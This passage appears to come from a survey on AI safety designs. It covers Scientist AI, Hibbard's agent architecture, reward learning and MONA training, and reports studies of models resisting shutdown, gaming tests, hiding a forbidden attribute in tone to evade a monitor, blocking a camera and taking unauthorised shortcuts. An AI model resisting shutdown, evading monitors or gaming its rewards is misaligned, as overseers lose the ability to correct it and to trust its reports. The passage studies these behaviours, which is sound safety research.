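The training objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the exact Bayesian probabilities for a given prior and fixed dataset, and it is zero only if they all match. Suppose the exact probability that a certain bank will fail is 3%. An answer of 30% might start a panic, and the panic might somehow benefit the Predictor. But during training, 30% scores worse than 3%, and what happens to the bank afterwards doesn't affect the score. This is Hibbard's argument about incentives, applied to a network's parameters instead of a list of programs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this kind of safety bet "architectural", because it relies on directing growing capability into explanation instead of action.

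The argument requires every question to have exactly one right answer. If a question assumes something impossible under the theories, the probability of any answer is zero divided by zero, and training can't penalise any of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a hidden agent could then choose answers that influence people, so the system has to detect and reject such questions. Hibbard's stage also lacks a single right answer when two programs tie.

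The symmetry that Bengio and colleagues require of training is meant to keep it from favouring errors that happen to steer the world. In one of their examples, a marker moves along a number line one step at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast when the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could drive the marker to 10 by publishing 3/4 whenever it is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. A symmetric predictor can't do this, because if it publishes 3/4 at position 5, it must publish 1/4 at position −5, which pushes the marker away from 10.

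However, a predictor that pushes the marker towards 0 from both sides is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception. The symmetry therefore only rules out steering towards outcomes that have an equally probable counterpart elsewhere.

### Compared with Hibbard's learning stage

Hibbard's stage outputs one program, while Scientist AI keeps many theories and averages their predictions. Suppose two theories explain a drug trial equally well. One gives the drug a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm and the other 20%, and the first is one bit shorter. With the prior from Hibbard's book, his stage would output the first theory, and its users would see a risk of 0.1%. Averaging the two theories, weighted by the same prior, gives 6.7%, which is much more useful to someone deciding whether to approve the drug.

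This advantage depends on the network finding both theories. Hibbard's exhaustive search is impractical, but it can't overlook a candidate. The 2025 proposal compares training a theory generator to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The searcher can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. If the network never proposes the second theory about the drug, the average falls back to 0.1%, and nothing in the answer shows that a theory is missing. The proposal suggests giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate, which would at least prevent it from overlooking what people already know.

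A smaller error is to find a good theory but get some of its details wrong. To guard against this, the proposal recommends estimating how far off the network's probabilities might be and leaving a larger safety margin when the estimate is uncertain. Engineers can check the winning score in Hibbard's design by recalculating it. Checking is harder in Scientist AI because the inference machine may itself estimate how well a theory fits the data, so one component's errors can affect the other.

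Hibbard's stage also stops after one report, whereas Scientist AI answers questions indefinitely. Its designers give it no memory between questions, so that it can't pursue a plan across many answers and identical questions get identical answers. Users can restore memory by including earlier answers in later questions. The two designs differ less here than they seem to, because people can also put any number of questions to the program that Hibbard's stage reports.

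The two designs differ more in how experiments are chosen. Hibbard's stage does not influence what its surrogates do. The 2025 proposal adds a third network that suggests experiments, which people then perform or simulate. Training favours experiments with a high "information gain", the amount by which the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right.

Suppose two theories are equally probable. An experiment can't help choose between them if both give a positive result a 90% probability, or if both give it 50%, even though the result is much harder to guess in the second case. If one theory gives a positive result a 90% probability and the other gives it 10%, the experiment yields about 0.53 bits of the one bit needed to identify the correct theory. Information gain therefore doesn't reward making the world more predictable, as a score for later accuracy might.

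But this network ranks actions by their expected results, and engineers should look for that step when checking a design. The most informative experiment could be dangerous or unethical, so the proposal uses Scientist AI to screen the suggestions. The network might also rank tampering with the source of the information highly. The proposal would prevent this by treating the AI's own computations as outside the imagined world in which it plans experiments. That removes the route to tampering from the network's model, but engineers still have to make sure that no such route exists in the laboratory. Fixing the schedule of experiments in advance, as with the surrogates' coin tosses, avoids the problem but wastes effort on experiments that teach little.

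### The safety theorem

The 2025 proposal contains no equations. It says that the answers approach the correct probabilities as computing power increases, giving strong safety guarantees in the limit. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem covers Predictors that are still some way from that limit.

In the theorem, the Predictor operates behind a guardrail. Designers describe a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software gets the Predictor's estimates of the probability of H if the answer were released and if it were withheld. It withholds the answer if, by these estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A Predictor counts as "dangerous" if, despite the guardrail, using it for the whole planned period would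 raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit.

Bengio and colleagues then sort Predictors into bands according to their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

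If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. But if C is a billion, the bound is only that the probability is at most 1, which is true of any probability. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the size of R depends heavily on it. If one in 100 Predictors has the general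 misconception that flattery is harmless, and this produces all 10,000 errors, R is at least 1/100. Networks are useful because they learn general rules, so general mistakes seem quite likely.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harmful Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This is plausible, but such accidents are hard to rule out. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether anything available to the training process, such as the size of its corrections, predicts which Predictors in a band are dangerous. They also suggest searching for dangerous Predictors directly. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

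The safety case also requires that even a perfect Bayesian Predictor be safe behind the guardrail, and checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and each answer raises the odds of H by 5%, which adds 0.049 to the log-odds, so the guardrail releases every answer. After 100 answers, the odds are about 131 times as high, and a probability of 0.01% has risen to 1.3%. Designers therefore need a risk budget for the whole period of use. Withholding an answer must also be the safe choice, which it may not be in an emergency ward.

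Finally, the theorem defines danger by the exact Bayesian probabilities, not by what would really happen. If two drugs interact harmfully but the dataset contains no evidence of it, a Predictor that misses the interaction still counts as safe. The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile questions, several Predictors interacting, or agents that use the Predictor as a component.

Readers who doubt that C is small can rely on a weaker result. If the Predictor converges on the exact probabilities, and a system using those probabilities with the guardrail would be safe, the whole system becomes equally safe. Bengio and colleagues also prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. At one level of strictness, an answer is unjustifiably confident if the Predictor gives more than 95% when the exact probability is below 90%, or less than 5% when it is above 10%. The proof assumes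 that the Predictor converges on the exact probabilities for nearly all the questions users will ask, from which the conclusion follows almost immediately. Neither result establishes how much computing power would be enough.

### What researchers have measured

LawZero announced the work as a new mathematical framework on 2 July 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and leave testing the design's assumptions about data and language to future work.

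The measurements on LawZero's research page concern ordinary language models. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The researchers either masked part of the activity, as in the training technique called dropout, or added random noise. All the models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout from noise.

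Developers sometimes use dropout in training, and Fornasiere and colleagues discuss whether a model could use this to detect that it is being trained. Such a signal would be useful to a deceptive subagent, and would remain even if developers removed clues from the training data. The study doesn't show that any of the models used the signal to deceive, but it gives the builders of a Scientist AI a reason to check their training method as well as their dataset.

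### Objections and replies

Even an AI that only answers questions can change what its readers do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts this and suggests asking the AI what would happen if its answer had no effect, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. This prevents self-fulfilling predictions but, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures, the answer then describes a world in which nobody received it. A second copy of the system can check whether releasing the answer would do harm. Bengio and colleagues instead leave the decision about what to release to the audited software around the Predictor. Both approaches require somebody to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

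A user could also turn the Predictor into an agent. The 2025 proposal describes a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and adds the resulting observations to the next query. The proposal relies on guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this, and says that technical measures alone won't be enough. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would at least be written in code that people can inspect, instead of hidden in the network. That helps an honest developer find the source of a problem but doesn't stop a dishonest one. Their guarantee also doesn't cover this case, because a system can be an agent even if its Predictor isn't, and using any model to choose actions brings problems of its own.

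Competition may make the design irrelevant, because an AI that can run experiments, use tools and learn from the results could outperform one that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding software can search databases and run programs for the Predictor, provided any learned component that chooses these steps aims at more accurate answers and not at effects on the world. They also argue that the Predictor would keep the abilities of an ordinary language model, since its rewritten data contain everything in the original text. They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested it. The 2025 proposal describes how profit and national rivalry push developers towards agents, and presents global coordination as the only way out of such a race. It suggests that safer AI with many of the same benefits might make an agreement easier to reach.

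Scientist AI might avoid this competition by supervising agents instead of replacing them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the surrounding software allows the installation only if the risks are below set limits. *AI Safety* describes this supervision as a complement to safety measures for the whole system.

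But according to the 2025 proposal, the supervisor must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, and raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the trusted one were equally capable. One possible answer is that judging a patch takes less work than writing it, so a supervisor might be a better judge than the agent without being as good a programmer. That would have to be shown for each kind of task, and it is least convincing for long plans whose harm appears only at the end.

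An agent can exploit a guardrail's approximation errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If an agent tries 10,000 harmful plans and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Under the 2025 proposal, the guardrail would reject suspicious questions, spend more time on explanations when it is uncertain, and use a stricter limit when its estimate could be far off. These measures should reduce the error rate, but they depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues doesn't help because it covers errors that arise in training, not errors that someone searches for afterwards.

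*AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the short-term plans for both components of Scientist AI rely on neural networks. It proposes an "Engineer AI" that would produce a proof of safety for each application, which ordinary software could then check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an agent would have little chance of getting a faulty proof accepted. But any such proof depends on a model of the world, and checking the proof would not reveal whether that model omits something important, such as a drug interaction.

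## Handing the model to a stage that acts

An omission in a model does most damage when something uses the model to choose actions, as the acting stage does in Hibbard's design. His proof for the learning stage doesn't extend to the acting stage, because the acting stage follows the planning rule. Under that rule, disabling a switch or taking a second machine can again raise the score.

The planning rule also tends to select plans that the model overrates. Suppose the acting stage compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0.5, and the model has an independent 1% chance of overrating each one by 0.3. The rating of a plan picked at random is 99% likely to be right. But the stage picks the plan with the highest rating, and the chance that the model overrates at least one of the 1,000 is 99.996%, so the stage will almost certainly choose an overrated plan.

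### Asking modelled people for their values

The acting stage also needs a utility function, and Hibbard doesn't want its designers to write one. He compares values to language, where translation programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better than programs built on linguists' rules. The record contains conversations between people and surrogates, so the acting stage can put questions to the modelled people and the learned model can predict how each person would answer.

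For each possible future z′, a history of the model's internal states, Hibbard has the stage ask each modelled person d to rate their recent experience between 0 and 1. The model gives probabilities for different replies, so the stage averages over them:

u_d(z′) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Here z″ runs over the continuations in which d answers within a time limit, and w(z″) is the rating d gives. If a modelled woman has a 60% chance of answering 0.9, a 30% chance of answering 0.4 and a 10% chance of not answering in time, her rating counts as (0.54 + 0.12)/0.9, or 0.73. Parents or guardians answer for young children.

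The ratings apply to the world as the model describes it, not to the stage's observations. Hibbard chose this because of the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-maximising agent would use it. An agent that got utility from seeing smiles could feed itself pictures of smiles. In Hibbard's version, the history also includes the act of switching on the box, so the model predicts more pictures of smiles but no increase in people's happiness. He shows this in two examples but does not prove it in general.

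The stage then averages the ratings of everyone on a list that its designers compile. Before averaging, it passes each rating through a function f that rises more steeply at the bottom, which favours helping people who are badly off. With f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, for instance, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 increases f(x) by 0.135, but raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 0.065. Hibbard considered maximising the lowest rating instead, following the philosopher John Rawls, but a single inconsolable person could keep that rating from rising whatever the stage did.

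### Changing people to raise their ratings

Hibbard points out that this utility function gives the stage an incentive to change people. Suppose everyone in a town would rate life beside a clean river at 0.8 and life beside a polluted one at 0.3. Cleaning the river would earn 0.8. If the stage could make the townspeople love pollution, they would rate the dirty river at 1, so the planning rule would select changing the townspeople over cleaning the river.

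His remedy is to have people rate the future by the values they hold when the acting stage starts. The stage uses two copies of the model, one stopped at the starting time and one run forward to the future z′. The modelled person in the first copy explores the world of the second through an interactive view with sound, then rates it. The unaltered townspeople rate the polluted town at 0.3 or less, however much their later selves enjoy it, so the stage gains nothing by altering them.

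The list of people is fixed for a similar reason, since the stage could otherwise create new people who were easy to please. Hibbard counts a dead person's rating as 0. If three people's ratings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, and the third person's death lowers it to 0.57. Dropping that person from the list would instead raise the average to 0.85, which would reward killing the least satisfied.

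However, the earlier person sees only a short stretch of the future, and Hibbard concedes that looking at a life is less accurate than living it. The stage therefore gains from any future that looks better than it is. This gives it an incentive to hide whatever people's earlier selves would dislike, though not to change their values to improve their later ratings.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that scoring by initial values can also lead an AI to change people. In one of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that maximises his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable, because the future he initially rates most highly happens to be one in which his values have changed. The AI gains nothing from the change in his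 values itself.

In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he objects to at first but comes to want. If the AI scores each step by Bob's values at the time, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him gives a positive total over three or more steps. Scoring by his initial values prevents this, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI started. Then the AI keeps him one, and if he changes his mind, the AI changes it back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

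They compare eight ways of deciding whose values, from which time, should count. All eight either reward some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. One cautious rule allows a policy only if none of the person's possible selves would prefer the AI to do nothing. Under this rule, the AI has to do nothing in Bob's case, because his two possible selves want opposite things.

### Whether the acting stage could cause extinction

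Hibbard has no proof that the acting stage avoids all unintended behaviour, but he claims that no unintended instrumental action will cause human extinction. He argues that every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so the utility function does too, and any action motivated by the function must increase the function's value.

This doesn't follow, because the planning rule maximises an average over possible outcomes and no rating can fall below 0. Suppose everyone would rate the world at 0.5 forever if nothing changed. A new technology would raise this to 0.8 forever if it worked, but cause immediate extinction if it failed. The stage would try it if the chance of extinction were below 37.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. With the function f above, the limit is still about 29%.

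If people rated the unchanged world at 0.99 and the improved one at 1, the limit would be 1%. How cautious the stage is therefore depends on how the modelled people use the scale between 0 and 1. The design doesn't make them reserve nearly all of that scale for the difference between survival and extinction.

Discounting also weakens the claim. With γ at 0.99 and ratings of 0.5, certain extinction 1,000 steps from now lowers the value of a plan by only about 0.002. Raising everyone's rating by 0.01 for a single step would outweigh that, unless people foresaw the extinction and gave lower ratings in the steps before it. Hibbard wants γ to be close to 1 so that long-term consequences count, but this moves the problem further into the future without removing it. The agent could also cause extinction because its model wrongly predicts that an action is safe.

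In the book, Hibbard calls the prospects of proving ethical properties of his proposal "very low". He recommends estimating the chance of failure and keeping the acting stage switched off until the estimated errors in its model and utility function fall below a set threshold. The advice is sensible, but these estimates rely partly on the same record as the model, and more of the same data wouldn't have revealed the error in the umbrella example.

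### Learning while acting

The acting stage keeps relearning its model from the latest history. Its choices determine what goes into that history, so they affect the next model and the stage's later scores. The fixed-history condition holds within each run but not for the two stages together.

Hibbard also wants the stage to update its utility function as people change. He argues that we wouldn't want the prejudices of past centuries to govern our world, and that an AI serving our old values would likewise be a catastrophe for our descendants. The stage's definition makes this update automatic, so his proof that certain agents never choose to alter their utility functions doesn't apply.

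The difficulty is how the stage should score the years after its utility function is updated. If it uses its present utility function, it scores the update as a loss, as a chess robot would a change of goal, and so has a reason to obstruct the update or to stop people's values from changing. If it uses the utility function it will have by then, it can raise its score by making future people easy to please, which is the problem the earlier values were meant to solve.

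Hibbard's 2015 answer builds on his self-modelling agent, which learns from its record how well past actions turned out under the changing utility function. He adds a filter that, in its strictest form, sets an action's value to 0 if people at any later time rate its results more highly than people did just before the action. This removes the reward for brain surgery that makes people content. But if people rate a world full of music lessons at 0.4 before the lessons and at 0.7 once they have learned to play, the strict filter removes the reward for the lessons too. It therefore discourages education, even though Hibbard hopes that advanced AI will educate people and that their values will improve as a result.

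### When an agent can steer what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for any agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. In the paper's main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent it asks recommends. Success in the recommended career is worth 10 for banking and 1 for medicine.

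If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process "riggable". A process is "unriggable" if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. This is true if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, because the child then has an even chance of each answer whichever parent it asks.

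An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets the reward if its side loses. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

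The stronger condition is that the process be "uninfluenceable", which means that facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h a complete history and μ a possible environment. The agent can affect what evidence it has about μ, but not which R goes with which μ. This would hold for the child if its parents always agreed. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. In the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough.

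A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking its mother, whatever its career. It still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point if it asks its father. Yet asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid where each move costs 0.1. The money lies one square from the start, as do the father and a stethoscope, and the mother is two squares away. An agent that asks nobody remains undecided and counts each career's reward at half weight. They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose reward is defined as whatever the mother would say if asked. They took her answer as correct:

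| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

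The second row is the most worrying for Hibbard's acting stage. There, the agent can predict the answer and avoids asking because the answer would lower its score. An acting stage scored by its future utility function could similarly avoid collecting data that would show people disliked its plans.

Armstrong and colleagues also illustrate the general remedy with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the reward. If somebody will write the reward in an hour's time, the agent can write it itself. If we tell the agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an hour's time had we never switched it on, it again can't influence the reward. The agent can't influence Hibbard's earlier values, as with the first envelope, but his updates risk letting it influence them, as with the second.

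The third envelope lets values develop, but only as they would have without the AI. Carroll and colleagues object that this rules out an AI helping people improve their values, and it could still push Derek into poetry. The agent also needs a good model of a world without itself, and that model becomes harder to check the longer the agent runs.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to prevent this in an acting stage must therefore fix in advance how it learns people's values, which leaves them unable to correct any mistake in the definition. If they keep the power to correct it, they give the stage a reason to influence their corrections.

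### Running an agent in a simulation

Hibbard also proposes using the learning stage's model as a simulated environment, where designers can run a proposed agent without letting it act in the world. At each step, the agent chooses a simulated action and the model returns a simulated observation, until a fixed end time. Because the model is probabilistic, the designers repeat the simulation many times. They then explore the resulting worlds with software that resembles Google Earth, and can also calculate figures such as people's wealth and health. The purpose is to see what kind of world the agent would try to bring about, and Hibbard doesn't expect the simulations to be accurate forecasts.

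The model may well include the fact that people test agents in simulations. If the agent's utility depended on the real world, the agent could use its simulated actions to manipulate the people watching. Hibbard therefore defines its utility entirely in terms of the simulated world, up to the end time. He argues that such an agent also has no reason to behave well in the test just to be released.

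The agent could still try to bribe the viewers by displaying a message that offers to work for them in the real world if they alter the simulation to raise its score. So nobody looks until the run has finished. The agent may know that people will eventually see its message, but by then they can't affect its score. Hibbard adds that viewers might be tempted to release a powerful agent for their own benefit even without an offer, and he wants test results to be public.

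The order of events matters here for the same reason as in the learning stage, and people can undo it in the same way. If designers view the results, adjust the agent and run it again, they may select agents whose worlds look good to viewers, including any that happen to produce persuasive displays. To guard against this, they would need to judge designs by measures chosen beforehand and limit how often they repeat the process.

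The test is better at revealing bad goals than bad predictions. If the model wrongly treats umbrella advice as a cause of rain, the simulation will repeat the error and show dry weather when the advice is withheld. The test may also miss rare disasters. If an agent causes a disaster in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent runs will not show it. Before using the agent, its designers must also redefine its utility in terms of the real world. An agent with that utility function would have a reason to behave well when it suspected a test, a danger that Hibbard's precaution removes only until the agent is released.

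### Rewarding one step at a time

Instead of keeping an agent out of the world, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit what its training rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each action to increase only the reward for that step, as though γ were 0. An overseer supplies the foresight by adding a reward for how useful the action seems for what comes later:

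π(s) = argmaxₐ [r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)]

The overseer must not base this approval on what the action actually leads to. Using the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the researchers prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current state and its current rewards, but not later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

In the switch example, disabling the switch earns nothing immediately, so a one-step agent does it only if the overseer approves. A person who saw no good reason to disable it wouldn't approve. But suppose the overseer instead bases approval on an accurate forecast of the agent's later utility. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, disabling the switch then earns 0 + 9 and ordinary work earns 1 + 4.26, so the one-step agent disables the switch, as the planning rule would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal forecasts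 of this kind, their method finds the best policy for the original reward. This shows that the method can perform well, but not that it is safe if the original reward was wrong. For safety, the overseer has to judge whether a plan is good, not just predict its score.

Farquhar and colleagues compared their method in three settings with ordinary reinforcement learning, which also rewards each action for what follows it. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on the share of those tests it passed. To leave room for improvement, the researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer. They trained it ten times with each method.

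With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. It scored well in training and badly on a separate set of proper tests. With one-step training and the same rewards, it scored lower in training but higher on the proper tests. One-step training didn't reinforce writing easy tests, because it didn't use the program's reward to train the step in which the model wrote the tests.

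In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that tone. With one-step training, it decided about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

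This protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each application, and approved the rewritten version based on the quality of the resulting decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the tone influenced the frozen copy. A similar problem could arise if Hibbard's learned model supplied the approval by simulating each action's outcome.

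The third setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. It can earn more by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With one-step training and exact approval, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

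Heath then replaced the exact approval with simple learned classifiers, which are closer to what a real overseer could provide. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. An agent that has learned to do almost nothing can't cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

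Even with good approval, the agent loses some ability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it, so one-step training would probably never have produced it. The method can still improve on imitation. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting position, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. But it won't learn strategies, harmful or excellent, whose value nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could usually detect and correct.

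The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a recommender with a one-step horizon always chooses because users lose trust in it only later. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. The method only removes an incentive from training, so an agent may still cheat over several steps if it finds an opportunity by chance or already tended to do so.

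## Testing a running system for such actions

One-step training removes an incentive for unintended instrumental actions, but testers still have to check whether the finished agent takes them when it can. An agent that resists being switched off in a test may not have taken one. Testers must establish that the action was available, that nobody requested it, and that it helped the agent keep running or gain computing power. They must also show that the agent does it less often when that benefit is removed.

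To check whether an agent disables a shutdown script to protect itself, testers can repeat the test with a script that switches off a printer instead. Suppose the agent disables the shutdown script in 30 of 100 runs and the printer script in 29 of 100. Its own survival then makes almost no difference, and it may be confused about scripts or acting out a story about a rebellious computer. If it disabled the printer script in only 3 runs, self-protection would be a much better explanation.

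An action is instrumental only if its benefit also helps the agent score higher later. In the switch example, an agent with no more utility to earn gains nothing by disabling the switch. A good test therefore includes a shutdown after the work is finished.

### Shutdown during a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 language models a series of maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

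Thorstad objects that this is a single task in which resistance harms nobody, and that the persistent cases come mostly from one model. He also cites a team at Google DeepMind that eliminated the resistance in three models by clarifying the instructions. The models complied even when the message said that a newer model would replace them. When the team tried a shutdown after the model had submitted its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs.

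The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. However, a model that chose its actions to solve the problems would behave the same way, resisting shutdown while problems remained and complying afterwards. Telling the model that shutdown comes first also changes what counts as success. The results are therefore evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake, which Hibbard did not assume, but the models may still have resisted because shutdown would stop them from finishing the problems.

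Gemini's written reasoning supports more than one explanation. When the user told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it failed to comply immediately in 16% of runs. In all of these runs, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, and in 89% of them it also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) moved the test into ordinary programming work. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents and developers at work, using six wordings and ten positions in each recording. Seven models received 63,000 requests in total. Each request came with a signature that the model could use to check whether the request was genuine.

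The models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three benchmarks.

Without signatures, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Ignoring an unsigned request may be sensible, since it could be fake. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Researchers can therefore mistake caution for resistance if their test gives an agent no way to identify the sender. But doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of them came after the agent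 had confirmed that the signature was valid.

One of the six wordings says that the team has cancelled the task and won't use the agent's changes, which nearly removes the benefit of continuing. It produced the fewest failures to comply on all three sets. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. But a message that a human overseer had ordered a halt produced a rate of only 0.4%, although it left the value of the task unchanged. Nearly all the failures behind the 2.7% came from Qwen, which failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain requests. The comparison fits instrumental reasoning, but the wording alone might explain it.

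### Removing the benefit

Yufei He and colleagues introduced an early benchmark of instrumental behaviour, InstrumentalEval, in 2025. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) describe it as narrow and say it mixes what models can do with what they tend to do. Their own benchmark focuses on what models tend to do when an ordinary alternative exists.

Researchers gave ten models seven tasks in simulated workplaces. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is too small. The agent can scale the service back and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include running a job under a more privileged account and interfering with the controls that would shut down a machine. The prompt never suggests the shortcut. Software inspects the state of the system, so the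 result doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The paper's rates and differences imply the following counts:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
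| The same, with a vague policy instead of a ban | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes for the task | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Many other studies lack a comparison like the fall from 17 to 1. Permission stayed the same and only the shortcut's usefulness changed, so general confusion or play-acting should have produced similar numbers in both conditions. But a permitted shortcut isn't clearly an unintended action. The benchmark doesn't test a shortcut that is both forbidden and useless, and a fall from the baseline's four cases would be hard to measure. If usefulness made no difference, four cases divided at random between two equal groups would still all land in the useful group one time in 16.

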